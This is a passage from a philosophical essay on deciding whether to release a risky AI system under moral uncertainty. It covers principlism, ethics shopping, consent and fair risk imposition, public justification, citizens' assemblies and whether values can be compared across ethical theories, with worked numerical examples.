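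Beauchamp and Childress concede that their principles are not a complete ethical theory and do little more than classify moral concerns until someone specifies them. But decision-makers never start from the principles alone, because they already have moral convictions, laws and professional norms to draw on. In his 1994 article, Beauchamp added that Clouser and Gert's own rules give no more moral guidance than specified principles do. He also denied that ethics needs a unified theory, because no set of rules could anticipate every conflict.

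Clouser and Gert's alternative is to describe a case in terms that everyone can understand, then ask what would happen if everyone knew that such conduct was allowed. If all impartial, rational people would favor publicly allowing it, it is justified. If they would disagree, it is controversial, and the theory does not settle the matter. Some such people would surely favor a public rule allowing staged releases of risky systems, and others would oppose it. The test is still useful to a board because it makes the board consider every developer in the same position, and a company may be less willing to grant a permission to its rivals than to itself.

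Annoni criticizes both sides. He thinks Beauchamp and Childress explain how principles acquire content but not what makes one specification legitimate and another self-serving, because they never say what impartiality requires. A doctor deciding whether to withhold information from a patient is both advocate and judge in her own case, as is a developer that specifies "acceptable risk" for a product it hopes to sell. Annoni also argues that Gert and his colleagues cannot derive all of medical ethics from ordinary morality, because doctors have special duties to their patients. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) identifies a different gap in principlism, the lack of a theory of what is good for people, without which nobody can specify or weigh the principles.

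Beauchamp and Childress tried to limit the role of intuition by setting conditions for overriding a moral norm, which Tomlinson examines in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*. The norm that prevails must have better reasons behind it and a realistic chance of achieving its aim, and there must be no morally preferable alternative. The decision-maker must also choose the smallest infringement that will achieve the aim and minimize its bad effects. Tomlinson objects that the condition about better reasons assumes what it is supposed to establish, and that the others only show whether a conflict is avoidable.

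His examples are persuasive. Beauchamp and Childress oppose compulsory HIV tests before marriage because counseling and voluntary tests would protect spouses better, so nobody has to weigh liberty against health. But they offer a single sentence about the possible consequences to defend telling a patient that he has tested positive when he doesn't want to know. In the release case, the conditions would help a board see that a staged release achieves most of what a full release would while infringing people's rights less. They would not help it choose between staged release and withholding, which depends on whether the benefits to patients justify the remaining infringement.

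### Ethics shopping and weights chosen afterwards

Critics in AI ethics use the term "ethics shopping" for a practice much like the anthology syndrome. An organization picks principles from the many published codes to fit what it already does, when it should change its conduct to meet a standard. More than 70 sets of recommendations appeared in about two years in the late 2010s. Many differ more in wording than in content, but loose wording makes it easier to read a convenient meaning into them. The usual remedy is a shared public standard, which makes it obvious when a company has written its own.

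An organization can shop for weights as well as principles. Suppose the release board gives the present-welfare view a weight of *w* and divides the rest equally between the other two views. The totals are:

- Full release: 100*w*
- Staged release: 80*w* + 65(1 − *w*) = 65 + 15*w*
- Withhold: 100(1 − *w*)

Withholding wins if *w* is below about 0.30, staged release wins from there up to about 0.76, and full release wins above that. Three round numbers are enough to produce all three decisions:

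| Weight on present welfare | Full release | Staged release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 68 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 72.5 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 77 | 20 |

Managers could give a respectable argument for each weight. One who wanted to withhold the system could defend 0.2 by saying that nobody can undo a catastrophe, and one who wanted a full release could defend 0.8 by saying that patients are dying now. If the managers see the scores before choosing the weight, the argument they give may not have influenced the decision.

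Staged release wins over almost the same range as under MEC, so people who choose their weights honestly don't need to agree on an exact figure here either. A manager could also abuse MEC by announcing a convenient credence after seeing the scores. But a credence commits the manager to a belief about which theory is right, and an ad hoc weight does not. If the manager claims a credence of 0.8 in the present-welfare view for this release after claiming 0.4 for the last one, colleagues can ask what argument justified the change.

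### Switching frameworks between decisions

Changing frameworks from one decision to the next can also leave an organization worse off by the standards of every theory it uses. Suppose a board gives some weight to theories A and B and must decide whether to release two systems. Withholding a system scores 0 on both theories. The releases score as follows:

| Decision | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
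| Release system 1 | +1 | −10 |
| Release system 2 | −10 | +1 |
| Release both | −9 | −9 |
| Withhold both | 0 | 0 |

The board follows theory A on the first system and theory B on the second, so it releases both. For each release, it can cite a real theory and a real benefit. But releasing both systems scores −9 under each theory, while withholding both would have scored 0. Each theory ranks withholding both above releasing both by its own standards, so we can tell that the board made a mistake without comparing values across the theories.

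A board that kept the same weights could not make this mistake. If the scores are treated as comparable, it would release system 1 only if the weight on theory A were above 10/11 (about 0.91), and system 2 only if that weight were below 1/11 (about 0.09). No single weight meets both conditions. A board that always followed one theory would also avoid the mistake. Under theory A, for example, it would release system 1 and withhold system 2, for a total score of +1 on that theory. Bargaining over both systems together could also prevent the mistake.

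The example assumes that each theory adds up its scores across decisions. Some theories of rights do not add wrongs done to different people, but that would not justify the board's choices here, because the comparison under each theory is between one grave wrong and one small benefit. Switching theories is not always harmful. If the board had followed theory B on the first system and theory A on the second, it would have withheld both. The danger is greatest for an organization that usually wants to release, because it will nearly always find a theory that supports release if it has several to choose from.

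### When blending is defensible

The two examples suggest four conditions for blending frameworks responsibly: the board fixes its weights in advance, treats like cases alike, reports how sensitive its decision is, and states its reasons. These conditions do not all give the same protection.

Fixing the weights in advance prevents both failures, provided the board also settles how it will score the options. Suppose it commits to weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, under which staged release beats withholding by 71 to 60. A manager who can't change the weights could still argue that vetted access is less safe than it looks. If that argument lowered staged release's scores on the risk-rights and long-term views by 20 points each, withholding would win by 60 to 59. The manager may be right, so the board can't refuse to revise scores. It can assign the scoring to people who don't know the weights,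 or ask for evidence that would have changed the score whichever option it favored.

If the board fixed its weights forever, it could not learn, and a charter tied to one theory would have the same problem. The board could instead change the weights between decisions, but only before seeing the next system's scores, so that nobody can introduce a new moral argument just to get a particular product approved.

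Treating like cases alike is harder to apply, because any two cases differ in some way. The board in the two-system example could say that system 1 was a medical tool and system 2 a research tool. A better test is whether the board can name the feature that justified changing frameworks and would apply the same distinction if it led to the opposite result. If the board followed theory A because the system was medical, it must follow theory A on the next medical system too, even when that means withholding it. Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a board could apply a bad distinction consistently.

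A sensitivity report gives the range of weights over which a decision stays the same. A board that chose staged release with a weight of 0.5 on present welfare could report that any weight from about 0.30 to 0.76 would lead to the same decision. A board that chose full release with a weight of 0.78 would have to disclose that lowering the weight by 0.02 would reverse its decision. Sensitivity reports are even more useful when compared, because they can reveal inconsistent weights across decisions. In the two-system example, the reports would show that releasing system 1 required a weight above 0.91 on theory A, while releasing system 2 required a weight below 0.09. Either report might look acceptable alone, but no single weight supports both releases.

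Stating reasons gives the least protection by itself. The board had a reason for each of its two releases, and Tomlinson's examples show how easily a reason for one side can be mistaken for an argument that it outweighs the other. The board could more usefully state what it gave up and what it would have refused to give up. For example, it might say that it accepted a small danger to bystanders in return for earlier treatment of a fatal disease, but would not have accepted the same danger for a better office assistant. Critics could then check the board's next decision against that statement.

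### Features that no rule foresaw

A defender of judgment can reply that these conditions require too much regularity. Beauchamp maintains that no system of principles or rules could cover every conflict in advance, and that people must take responsibility for how they apply principles to particular cases. A more general version of this idea is the thesis that morality cannot be reduced to a code. *Principlism, uncodifiability, and the problem of specification* observes that this thesis, if true, is a serious problem for theories that derive every duty from a single value, but not obviously for pluralist theories whose principles allow exceptions.

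Suppose the developer in the release case trained its system partly on the records of people with a rare disease, and promised them early access in return. The board's scores would not reflect this promise, because the present-welfare view counts these people's health the same as anyone else's, and the other two views concern consent and catastrophe. Most people would still think the developer owed them something, and Ross's list of duties includes keeping promises. The board could add a fourth view to its table, but only after someone noticed that the promise mattered. No formula can identify such an omission, so even a board that uses MEC must use judgment to decide what to include in the calculation.

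This is a good argument for letting judgment add considerations, but a weaker one for letting it change the weights of familiar ones. The board can honor the promise by including the patients in the staged release, without changing its weights for welfare, rights and the long-term future. If the board claimed that the promise also made the danger to bystanders less important, it would have to explain why.

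The board can also turn a new judgment into a rule for later cases, as Beauchamp does when he specifies the duties of doctors who conduct research. It might decide that anyone who supplies data in return for promised access must get that access in the first stage of any release. The rule would bind the developer even when following it was expensive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Albert Jonsen, a leading modern defender of casuistry, or case-by-case reasoning, came to accept that principles can justify decisions, while Beauchamp and Childress, who defend principles, came to accept an important role for cases. According to Beauchamp, casuistry declined after 1650 because its practitioners could easily justify opposite conclusions. He warns that modern casuists will fail for the same reason unless they rely on more stable principles.

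An organization can watch for that problem by recording every exception, the unforeseen feature that prompted it, and the option it favored. Unforeseen features should sometimes count for a release and sometimes against it. If nine out of ten exceptions over several years made release easier, the board would have reason to suspect that it was responding to something other than the features it cited.

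## Justifying the risk to the people who bear it

All the methods so far let the developer decide, as long as it takes the competing ethical theories into account. Some critics argue that before a developer asks which option scores best, it must show that it has the right to put other people in danger. In the release case, consent matters mainly to one view with a credence of 0.35, and the other views can outweigh that view. These critics hold that a high total score cannot support a release until the developer can justify the risk to the people who would bear it.

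### Consent and the veto problem

Häggström compares the release of a frontier model to a taxi ride. The driver reaches a rising drawbridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the 8 billion people GPT-5 might endanger.

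A doctor explains the risks of a treatment, and the patient may refuse it. If everyone affected by a technology had the same power, a single refusal would stop it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) observes that any resident of a town could then forbid all the others to drive, and any neighbor could veto a coal fire, because both activities slightly endanger other people. The result would be a "society of stalemates". A majority vote would avoid this, but Hansson does not regard it as informed consent, because the people who lose the vote cannot opt out.

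Philosophers sometimes ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps, because people who follow different rules for handling risk may never agree, even under fair conditions. Consent also comes late. It lets people accept or refuse a finished plan, when some might have wanted a different one.

Häggström accepts that individual consent is unworkable for projects on this scale, but he thinks AI companies still need the democratic consent of the population as a whole, partly because AI is likely to disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society even if no catastrophe occurs. Real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Even such an election would leave out most of the people at risk, since a global catastrophe would also kill people who had no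 vote in the developer's country.

### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

One way to avoid giving everyone a veto is to permit any risk below a certain probability. Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, objects that theories of rights give no basis for choosing that probability. Under these theories, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so there is no obvious reason to permit a small chance of a much greater harm.

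Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, adds that people can seldom tell whether they are below such a limit. If a country records 365 serious accidents in 365 million hours of dog walking, the average risk is one in a million per hour, but the owner of a particular pit bull cannot work out from that average how dangerous this walk will be. An AI developer is in a worse position because it has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate even an average.

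Hansson starts from a right not to face risks that other people create, and asks what could override it. Net benefit is not enough to override it, because that standard would let a factory endanger its neighbors for the profit of people who live elsewhere. But requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict. Other people's driving endangers you without benefiting you, but you gain from a practice that lets you drive too. People also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live near a factory whose products you never use and depend on a distant factory that endangers someone else.

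A system of exchanges can still be unjust, for example if one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore permits a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" means the person exposed. Under this rule, a developer must explain why this particular person should face the danger, as well as why the danger is worth accepting overall.

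Suppose a full release gives everyone in the world a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe. Six billion people live in countries whose hospitals will use the system, and it will save 5 in every 10,000 of them. The other two billion will get no benefit from it. The release passes a test of net benefit because it saves 3 million lives and causes an expected 800,000 deaths. It fails Hansson's test, unless the two billion benefit from other risks that the same social system permits, because they bear an expected 200,000 deaths and gain nothing from the release. If the developer extended access so that the system also saved 2 in every 10,000 of them, everyone would gain on balance. The developer would then have to show that this smaller share was fair.

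The rule therefore gives a developer something practical to do, unlike a demand for universal consent. The developer could widen access or pay for hospitals to use the system, though it would have to check that wider access did not add too much danger. The rule fits a risk of extinction less well. People accept an exchange of risks partly because they expect to benefit later, and extinction would end the exchange. Future generations take no part in the exchange, so on the long-term view the rule leaves out the main reason for caution.

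### Public justification under moral uncertainty

Hansson's criterion depends on a right that a utilitarian might reject. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, ask whether someone who is unsure about ethics has reason to seek public acceptance anyway. They discuss the public justification principle, which says that a government may enforce a coercive law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. The principle never requires a government to enforce a law, even one that everybody accepts.

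Justifying a law to people usually requires only that each reasonable person consider it better than nothing, or at least something they can live with. They can accept it for different reasons. Barrett and Schmidt suggest treating people as reasonable about a law if their judgment of it has a significant chance of being right.

Suppose that at least one reasonable person judges each proposed law correctly. A government that enforces only laws that no reasonable person rejects will then never enforce an unjustified one. But it will also fail to enforce many good laws, and this simple argument ignores how serious each mistake would be. Barrett and Schmidt therefore assume MEC and give four reasons why enforcing a law that some reasonable people reject is usually the greater moral risk:

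- A reasonable person's objection is evidence that the law is wrong.
- Some theories hold that imposing a rejected law is disrespectful or damages trust. No plausible theory holds that public justification is bad in itself, so even a little credence in those theories counts in its favor.
- Many theories hold that coercion needs a special justification, or that wrongful acts are worse than wrongful omissions. No plausible theory holds the reverse.
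- If the standard for acceptance is low, a law fails only when someone thinks it very bad. The remaining objections are therefore serious, and fewer good laws fail.

The second and third reasons depend on asymmetries, so they carry some weight even for someone who is not confident in any theory of rights. The fourth strengthens the other three. Together, the four support following the principle as a general policy. Barrett and Schmidt compare it to a ban on torture. A government might do best to keep such a ban even if torture would be justified in a few rare cases, because the risk of using torture wrongly is so high. A developer that profits from releases has a similar reason to commit to the principle in advance, since it is likely to see exceptions where there are none.

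Barrett and Schmidt conclude, however, that the policy cannot be absolute. Suppose a tax on meat would prevent enormous animal suffering, but some reasonable people think animals do not matter morally and find the tax intolerable. Factory farms kill more than 100 billion animals each year, so even a 5% credence that this is wrong makes the stakes very high. The same problem arises whenever people disagree about whether a group counts morally, as they do about future generations.

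Barrett and Schmidt consider excluding people who deny that such groups matter, but that view is serious and has some chance of being right. They instead treat public justification as an important consideration that very high stakes can override. It counts for more when more people object and when their objections are stronger.

### What the affected groups could accept

The presumption in Barrett and Schmidt's third reason counts against release, because releasing the system exposes people to a danger they cannot avoid, and a developer coerces nobody by withholding its own system. But a regulator that bans the release does coerce the developer and its customers, and must justify the ban to them. It can reply that most theories that distrust coercion still allow laws that protect people from dangers created by others.

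The two undemanding standards for acceptance lead to different decisions in the release case. If an option must be no worse than nothing, and "nothing" means withholding the system, both kinds of release fail. Even staged release scores only 60 on the risk-rights view and 70 on the long-term view, while withholding scores 100 on both. If an option only has to be tolerable, and 50 points count as tolerable, staged release passes on all three views.

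Taking account of the number and strength of objections makes the choice of standard less critical. Suppose the public is divided among the three views in the same proportions as the organization's credences, and people object to any option that scores below 65. One simple measure of the total objection is the share of people who object multiplied by how far the option falls short for them:

| Option | Share who object | Shortfall | Total objection |
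|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 60% | 65 | 39 |
| Staged release | 35% | 5 | 1.75 |
| Withhold | 40% | 65 | 26 |

With a threshold of 65, the board had no acceptable option under hypothetical retrospection. By the measure used here, about a third of the public has a mild objection to staged release, while larger groups have severe objections to the alternatives. However, this measure puts everyone's scores on one scale, as MEC does.

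People's interests also affect what they can accept. Patients waiting for treatment could accept either kind of release, as long as a staged one reached their hospitals, but they could reasonably reject withholding the system. Bystanders who would share in the benefits could probably accept a staged release with close monitoring. People in countries the benefits would not reach have a strong objection to any release until the developer makes some provision for them. Nobody can ask future generations what they would accept, so someone else has to represent them.

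Barrett and Schmidt give more weight to objections from within a society, partly because its members have interests at stake and live under its laws. A global catastrophe threatens foreigners' interests just as much, even though they do not live under those laws, so a developer has less reason than a government passing a local law to discount their objections.

The patients' objection to withholding can be serious. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, clinic records that Claude had turned into digital dashboards revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no count of lives saved, but delays to work like this could plausibly lead to deaths. Hansson's rule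 does not address this loss, because it limits the risks people may impose and never requires anyone to take a useful risk. Barrett and Schmidt's principle does address it, since a developer could be justified in releasing a system over some reasonable objections if withholding it would let enough patients die.

A developer could vet the organizations in these examples, so a staged release would preserve much of the benefit. Patients therefore have a much weaker complaint against a staged release than against withholding the system. They could still object if vetting took too long or left out the clinics they depend on.

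### Public input at AI companies

Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that nobody elected him to make that choice and that a few executives and officials are making such decisions in private meetings. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself has called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI.

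The companies' own consultations have mostly concerned how models should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers collected the public's preferences through Polis, an online platform for deliberation, turned them into a written "constitution", and trained a language model to follow it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the document now used to train Claude as the company's own vision of the model's values.

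OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests to a model and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others, and set some aside as impractical or contrary to its principles. It did not check the final wording with the participants.

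For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. A later Anthropic survey covered 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes and 64% worried about losing jobs to AI. Most (71%) wanted AI regulated, and only 15% trusted AI companies to govern what they build.

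These exercises can help a developer understand what the public values, but none asked people to decide on a release. Someone can hope for a cure without agreeing to a particular risk of catastrophe to get it sooner. Similarly, OpenAI's participants did not accept a model's dangers by ranking its answers.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose giving the public a more direct role through a citizens' assembly that would help set the pace of development. The assembly would be representative of humanity and independent of both AI companies and governments. Landemore and Tang think many developers would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, and that an independent assembly could help create that trust.

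### Mistaken majorities, staged consultation and secrecy

The public can be wrong about the facts as well as the ethics. Opinion polls are a poor guide because they seldom make people face the tradeoffs. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a survey in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast, but that doesn't show how many months of delayed treatment they would accept. Questions that state a tradeoff are better, such as one in a poll that Austin cites, in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

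Under Barrett and Schmidt's principle, objections count as evidence, but majorities can still be wrong. The evidence is stronger when people reach their judgments independently than when they repeat the same campaign's message. Public acceptance permits a release but doesn't require it, so a developer with evidence of a danger that voters underestimated could still withhold the system. A majority that wrongly opposes release is a harder problem, because patients would suffer as a result. The developer could override that majority if the stakes were high enough, but because it stands to gain from release, it should need much stronger evidence to do so than to withhold the system.

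Consultation can also be for show. In its exercise, OpenAI chose the questions and decided which suggestions to adopt, and it listed doubts about legitimacy among the limitations. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, goes further, arguing that a company document as thorough as Anthropic's constitution can appear to settle questions that should remain open to public debate.

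The best protection is for the developer to commit itself before it knows the result. It could announce which findings would delay or stop a release, let an independent body choose the participants and questions, and publish a reply to each recommendation, giving the kind of reasons van de Poel asks for. Landemore and Tang argue that outside evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the company hires them and sets the thresholds they apply. The same is true of a citizens' panel, which is only research on public opinion if none of its possible answers would change the developer's decision.

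A developer must keep some information secret when it consults the public. For example, it cannot publish instructions for a cyberattack to ask whether the risk is acceptable. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested one possible solution, using AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf and could consider information that companies cannot share. In a study with 746 participants, people preferred these agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents also had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, so people who were better at instructing an agent could gain an unfair advantage.

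A developer can avoid much of the problem by separating the technical evidence from the moral question. Independent experts with access to the secret material can report how dangerous a system is and how uncertain they are. Members of the public can then decide how much danger they would accept in exchange for earlier treatment, and who should benefit, without learning how an attack would work. The public would still have to trust the experts, which is another reason the developer should not choose them.

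Lack of time is a weaker reason for not consulting the public than it first appears. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents considered how their local government should use AI. Over three weekends, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. A global assembly on catastrophic risk would take much longer to organize, but it would not have to meet before every release. It could set standards for a class of systems, including the conditions for moving from staged to full release, and the developer could apply them to each new model. If a model fell outside those standards, the developer could withhold it or keep access restricted until the assembly met again.

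## Whether values can be compared across theories

A citizens' assembly deciding how much danger to accept in return for earlier treatment has to weigh patients' health against bystanders' rights. MEC requires a similar weighing between whole ethical theories. The table in the release case assumes this is possible, since it treats ten points on one view as worth ten points on any other. Philosophers call such a claim an intertheoretic comparison. Some deny that these claims are ever true, and those who accept them disagree about what makes them true.

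### The missing exchange rate

A cardinal theory's scores reflect how it ranks gambles. Staged release scores 80 on the present-welfare view because, on that view, it is as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of full release and a 20% chance of withholding. Such judgments fix the ratios between differences in value on one theory, but not the unit. Changing the present-welfare scores from 100, 80 and 0 to 1,000, 800 and 0 would represent the same view but give it ten times the influence under MEC.

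Some decisions can be made without a common unit for comparing theories. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) describes Jane, who can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so she should order it regardless of how the two views compare. The release case has no such option, because each of the three options is worse than another on at least one view.

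Suppose that one point on the long-term view is worth *k* points on either of the other views, which still share a scale. With the original credences, the totals are:

- Full release: 40
- Staged release: 53 + 17.5*k*
- Withhold: 35 + 25*k*

Staged release scores higher when *k* is below 2.4, and withholding scores higher above that. The earlier example of fanaticism needed a ratio of 68 because the long-term view had a credence of only 1%. Here its credence is 25%, so a modest difference in scale is enough to change the decision.

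### The skeptics' arguments

Several philosophers, including Edward Gracely, think that ethical theories differ too much in kind to be weighed against each other. Gracely recommends following the theory most likely to be right. Makins (2025) calls this difficulty the Reference Problem in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*. The present-welfare view measures how well people's lives go, while the risk-rights view measures how far an act respects people's claims against others. Neither contains any information about the other's units, and no third theory converts between them. Gustafsson and Torpman relied on a similar doubt when they defended My Favorite Theory.

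Even closely related theories are often hard to compare, so differences in subject matter are not the only obstacle. For example, prioritarianism could favor the worst off by giving benefits to them more importance than utilitarianism does, or by giving benefits to the better off less. Both descriptions produce the same rankings. Makins calls this the Scale Problem.

*Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) gives a general version of this argument. According to MacAskill and colleagues, it starts from the idea that a theory's ranking of gambles determines how large a difference in value is. Each theory's ranking leaves its unit of value arbitrary. If theories contain nothing beyond their rankings, it is therefore meaningless to call one theory's unit larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to compare values across theories has to find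 something in the theories besides their rankings.

Nissan-Rozen also offers a counterexample to MEC and a wider family of rules, and attributes their failure to the assumption that comparisons between theories are meaningful. The counterexample concerns people who face moral and empirical uncertainty together, as a board could if it did not know how cautious morality requires it to be. On a more cautious version of the present-welfare view, staged release might be as good as a 90% chance of full release, and so score 90 instead of 80. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the argument needs a principle called Standard Dominance, which nobody who is unsure how much caution morality requires should find plausible. This reply may defeat the counterexample, but it doesn't address the argument about arbitrary units.

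Hedden objects that even natural comparisons have absurd results. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism favors the policy because total happiness doubles, while average utilitarianism opposes it. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, MEC recommends the policy to anyone less than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Changing the exchange rate doesn't solve the problem, because the average view then dominates decisions about small population increases and the total view dominates decisions about large ones.

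MacAskill and colleagues answer by comparing this with uncertainty about facts. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed. Likewise, an unwelcome recommendation from MEC may be a reason to doubt MEC, but it is a poor reason to deny that the stakes are higher on one theory than on another.

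They also point out that some comparisons seem obvious. If animals have the same rights as humans, killing them is much more wrong than it would be otherwise. We also understand the statement that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A skeptic could say that Laura has only moved stealing down her ranking of acts, but a change of rank would not explain why a small chance that animals have rights seems a good reason to avoid eating them. These examples show that the skeptics' conclusion is too sweeping, but not that a board can compare the risk-rights and long-term views, which differ in much more than one belief.

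### A universal scale of choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues argue that two theories can rank every option and gamble identically and still differ in how much is at stake. They imagine Sophie, who believes that her relationships with family and friends give their welfare extra value. She then decides that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could have concluded either that relationships add no value, so her friends and family matter less than she had thought, or that she is related to everyone in the way that counts, so strangers matter more. It would be fitting for her to feel disappointed in the first case and newly connected to others in the second.

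The argument about arbitrary units left out a theory's explanation of why welfare matters. The two versions of Sophie's new view give different explanations, even though they recommend the same acts. MacAskill and colleagues call the version with higher stakes an amplified version of the other.

Defenders of amplification explain how it is possible by comparing choiceworthiness with mass. Some philosophers think that an object's mass consists only in its relations to other objects, such as being twice as heavy as one of them. Others think that each object has a mass of its own, which explains these relations. On the second view, a world in which everything was twice as massive would differ from ours. If choiceworthiness is also a property that each option has in itself, we can place every theory on a universal scale.

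The proposal makes comparisons between theories meaningful, but a board must still decide how much credence to give each amplified version of a theory. It could do this by the usual methods of ethics, such as testing its judgments about particular cases, but small differences in credence can change the decision. If the board gave a tenth of its credence in the long-term view to a version amplified ten times and the rest to the original, the average value of *k* would be 1.9, and the board would choose staged release. If it gave the amplified version a fifth, *k* would average 2.8, and the board would withhold the system.

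### Comparing theories through what they share

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested finding a difference in value on which two theories agree and using it as the common unit. Sepielli's version requires only that both theories give the same ratio between the differences in value among three options. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree, for example, that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one.

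MacAskill and colleagues show that Sepielli's proposal leads to contradictions. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If both women are 16, treating one of them is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale and 9 on the utilitarian scale. If both are 64, it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian scale and still 9 on the utilitarian one. Under the proposal, one prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second. Sepielli has since given up the proposal.

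Tarsney compares theories using the reasons they share instead of the ratios they share. If one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, we should assume that beauty counts equally in both unless we have a reason to think otherwise. This works well when one theory extends another. For example, a utilitarian who starts to count animals' welfare doesn't usually start to think humans matter less.

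The method can still give inconsistent results when several theories overlap. Suppose a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge equals a unit of beauty on another, and a unit of beauty equals two units of pleasure on a third. If each value counts the same in every theory, a unit of pleasure equals two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that anyone with these views needs some further belief to explain why the value of pleasure changes. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes people ought to have beliefs about how theories compare, which the skeptic denies.

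A release board can use shared content to calculate a value for *k*. Suppose the long-term view counts the lives of people now alive exactly as the present-welfare view does, and then adds future lives. Suppose a full release would save 2 million living people but carry a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which would prevent 20 trillion future lives. The expected loss is 20 million future lives. Withholding is then better than full release by about 18 million lives on the long-term view, while full release is better by about 2 million on the present-welfare view. Each difference spans 100 points in the table, so *k* is about 18/2, or 9, well above the threshold of 2.4.

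The risk-rights view shares no such unit with the others, but a broader theory could link them. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Abel does not know whether only pleasure matters, only achievement matters, or both do. He is sure how to trade them off if both matter, and he uses that exchange rate to compare the two narrower theories. A board member with some credence in a pluralist view like W. D. Ross's could do the same for welfare and rights. This method fails for someone who thinks the two values could not be compared even if both mattered.

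### Inferring comparisons from choices

Jacob Ross also suggested working out how values compare across theories from what an uncertain person should do. If someone with 10% credence in one theory and 90% in a rival should still follow the first, the difference in value between the options must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the rival.

Stefan Riedener takes a related approach and supports it with a theorem. Roughly, if a person's rankings under moral uncertainty meet the consistency requirements of expected value theory and follow any judgment that all the theories share, we can describe the person as maximizing expected value. The rankings then determine the exchange rates between theories.

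A board could try this by considering a simpler choice between staged release and withholding, with credence only in the present-welfare and long-term views. Staged release is better by 80 points on the present-welfare view, and withholding is better by 30*k* on the long-term view. If the board would find the two options equally good with 50% credence in each view, *k* must be 80/30, or about 2.7, and it should withhold the system in the actual case. If it would find them equally good only with 60% credence in the long-term view, *k* would be about 1.8, and it should choose a staged release in the actual case.

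MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the explanation. We think a small credence in Singer's view gives people reason to donate because we already believe a great deal is at stake if he is right. The objection matters if the aim is to explain what makes comparisons true, but a board can still use the method to check its own consistency. Its answers to several simple cases should all imply the same exchange rate. If they don't, the board has found a conflict in its judgments before making a decision it may be unable to reverse.

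### Replacing the theories' values with desires

Makins thinks the problem arises from asking how much value each theory assigns to an option. He would have decision-makers ask how much they would desire the option if the theory were true. If *d*(*A*|*T*ᵢ) is the strength of that desire, they should choose the option with the highest total of

*C*₁ × *d*(*A*|*T*₁) + *C*₂ × *d*(*A*|*T*₂) + … + *C*ₙ × *d*(*A*|*T*ₙ).

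All the numbers now measure one person's desires, so they share a scale even if the theories do not. People compare desires across different suppositions all the time, for instance when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is raining. The method also works for theories that provide no scores, such as the Ten Commandments, because someone can imagine that lying is forbidden and ask how much they would then want to avoid it.

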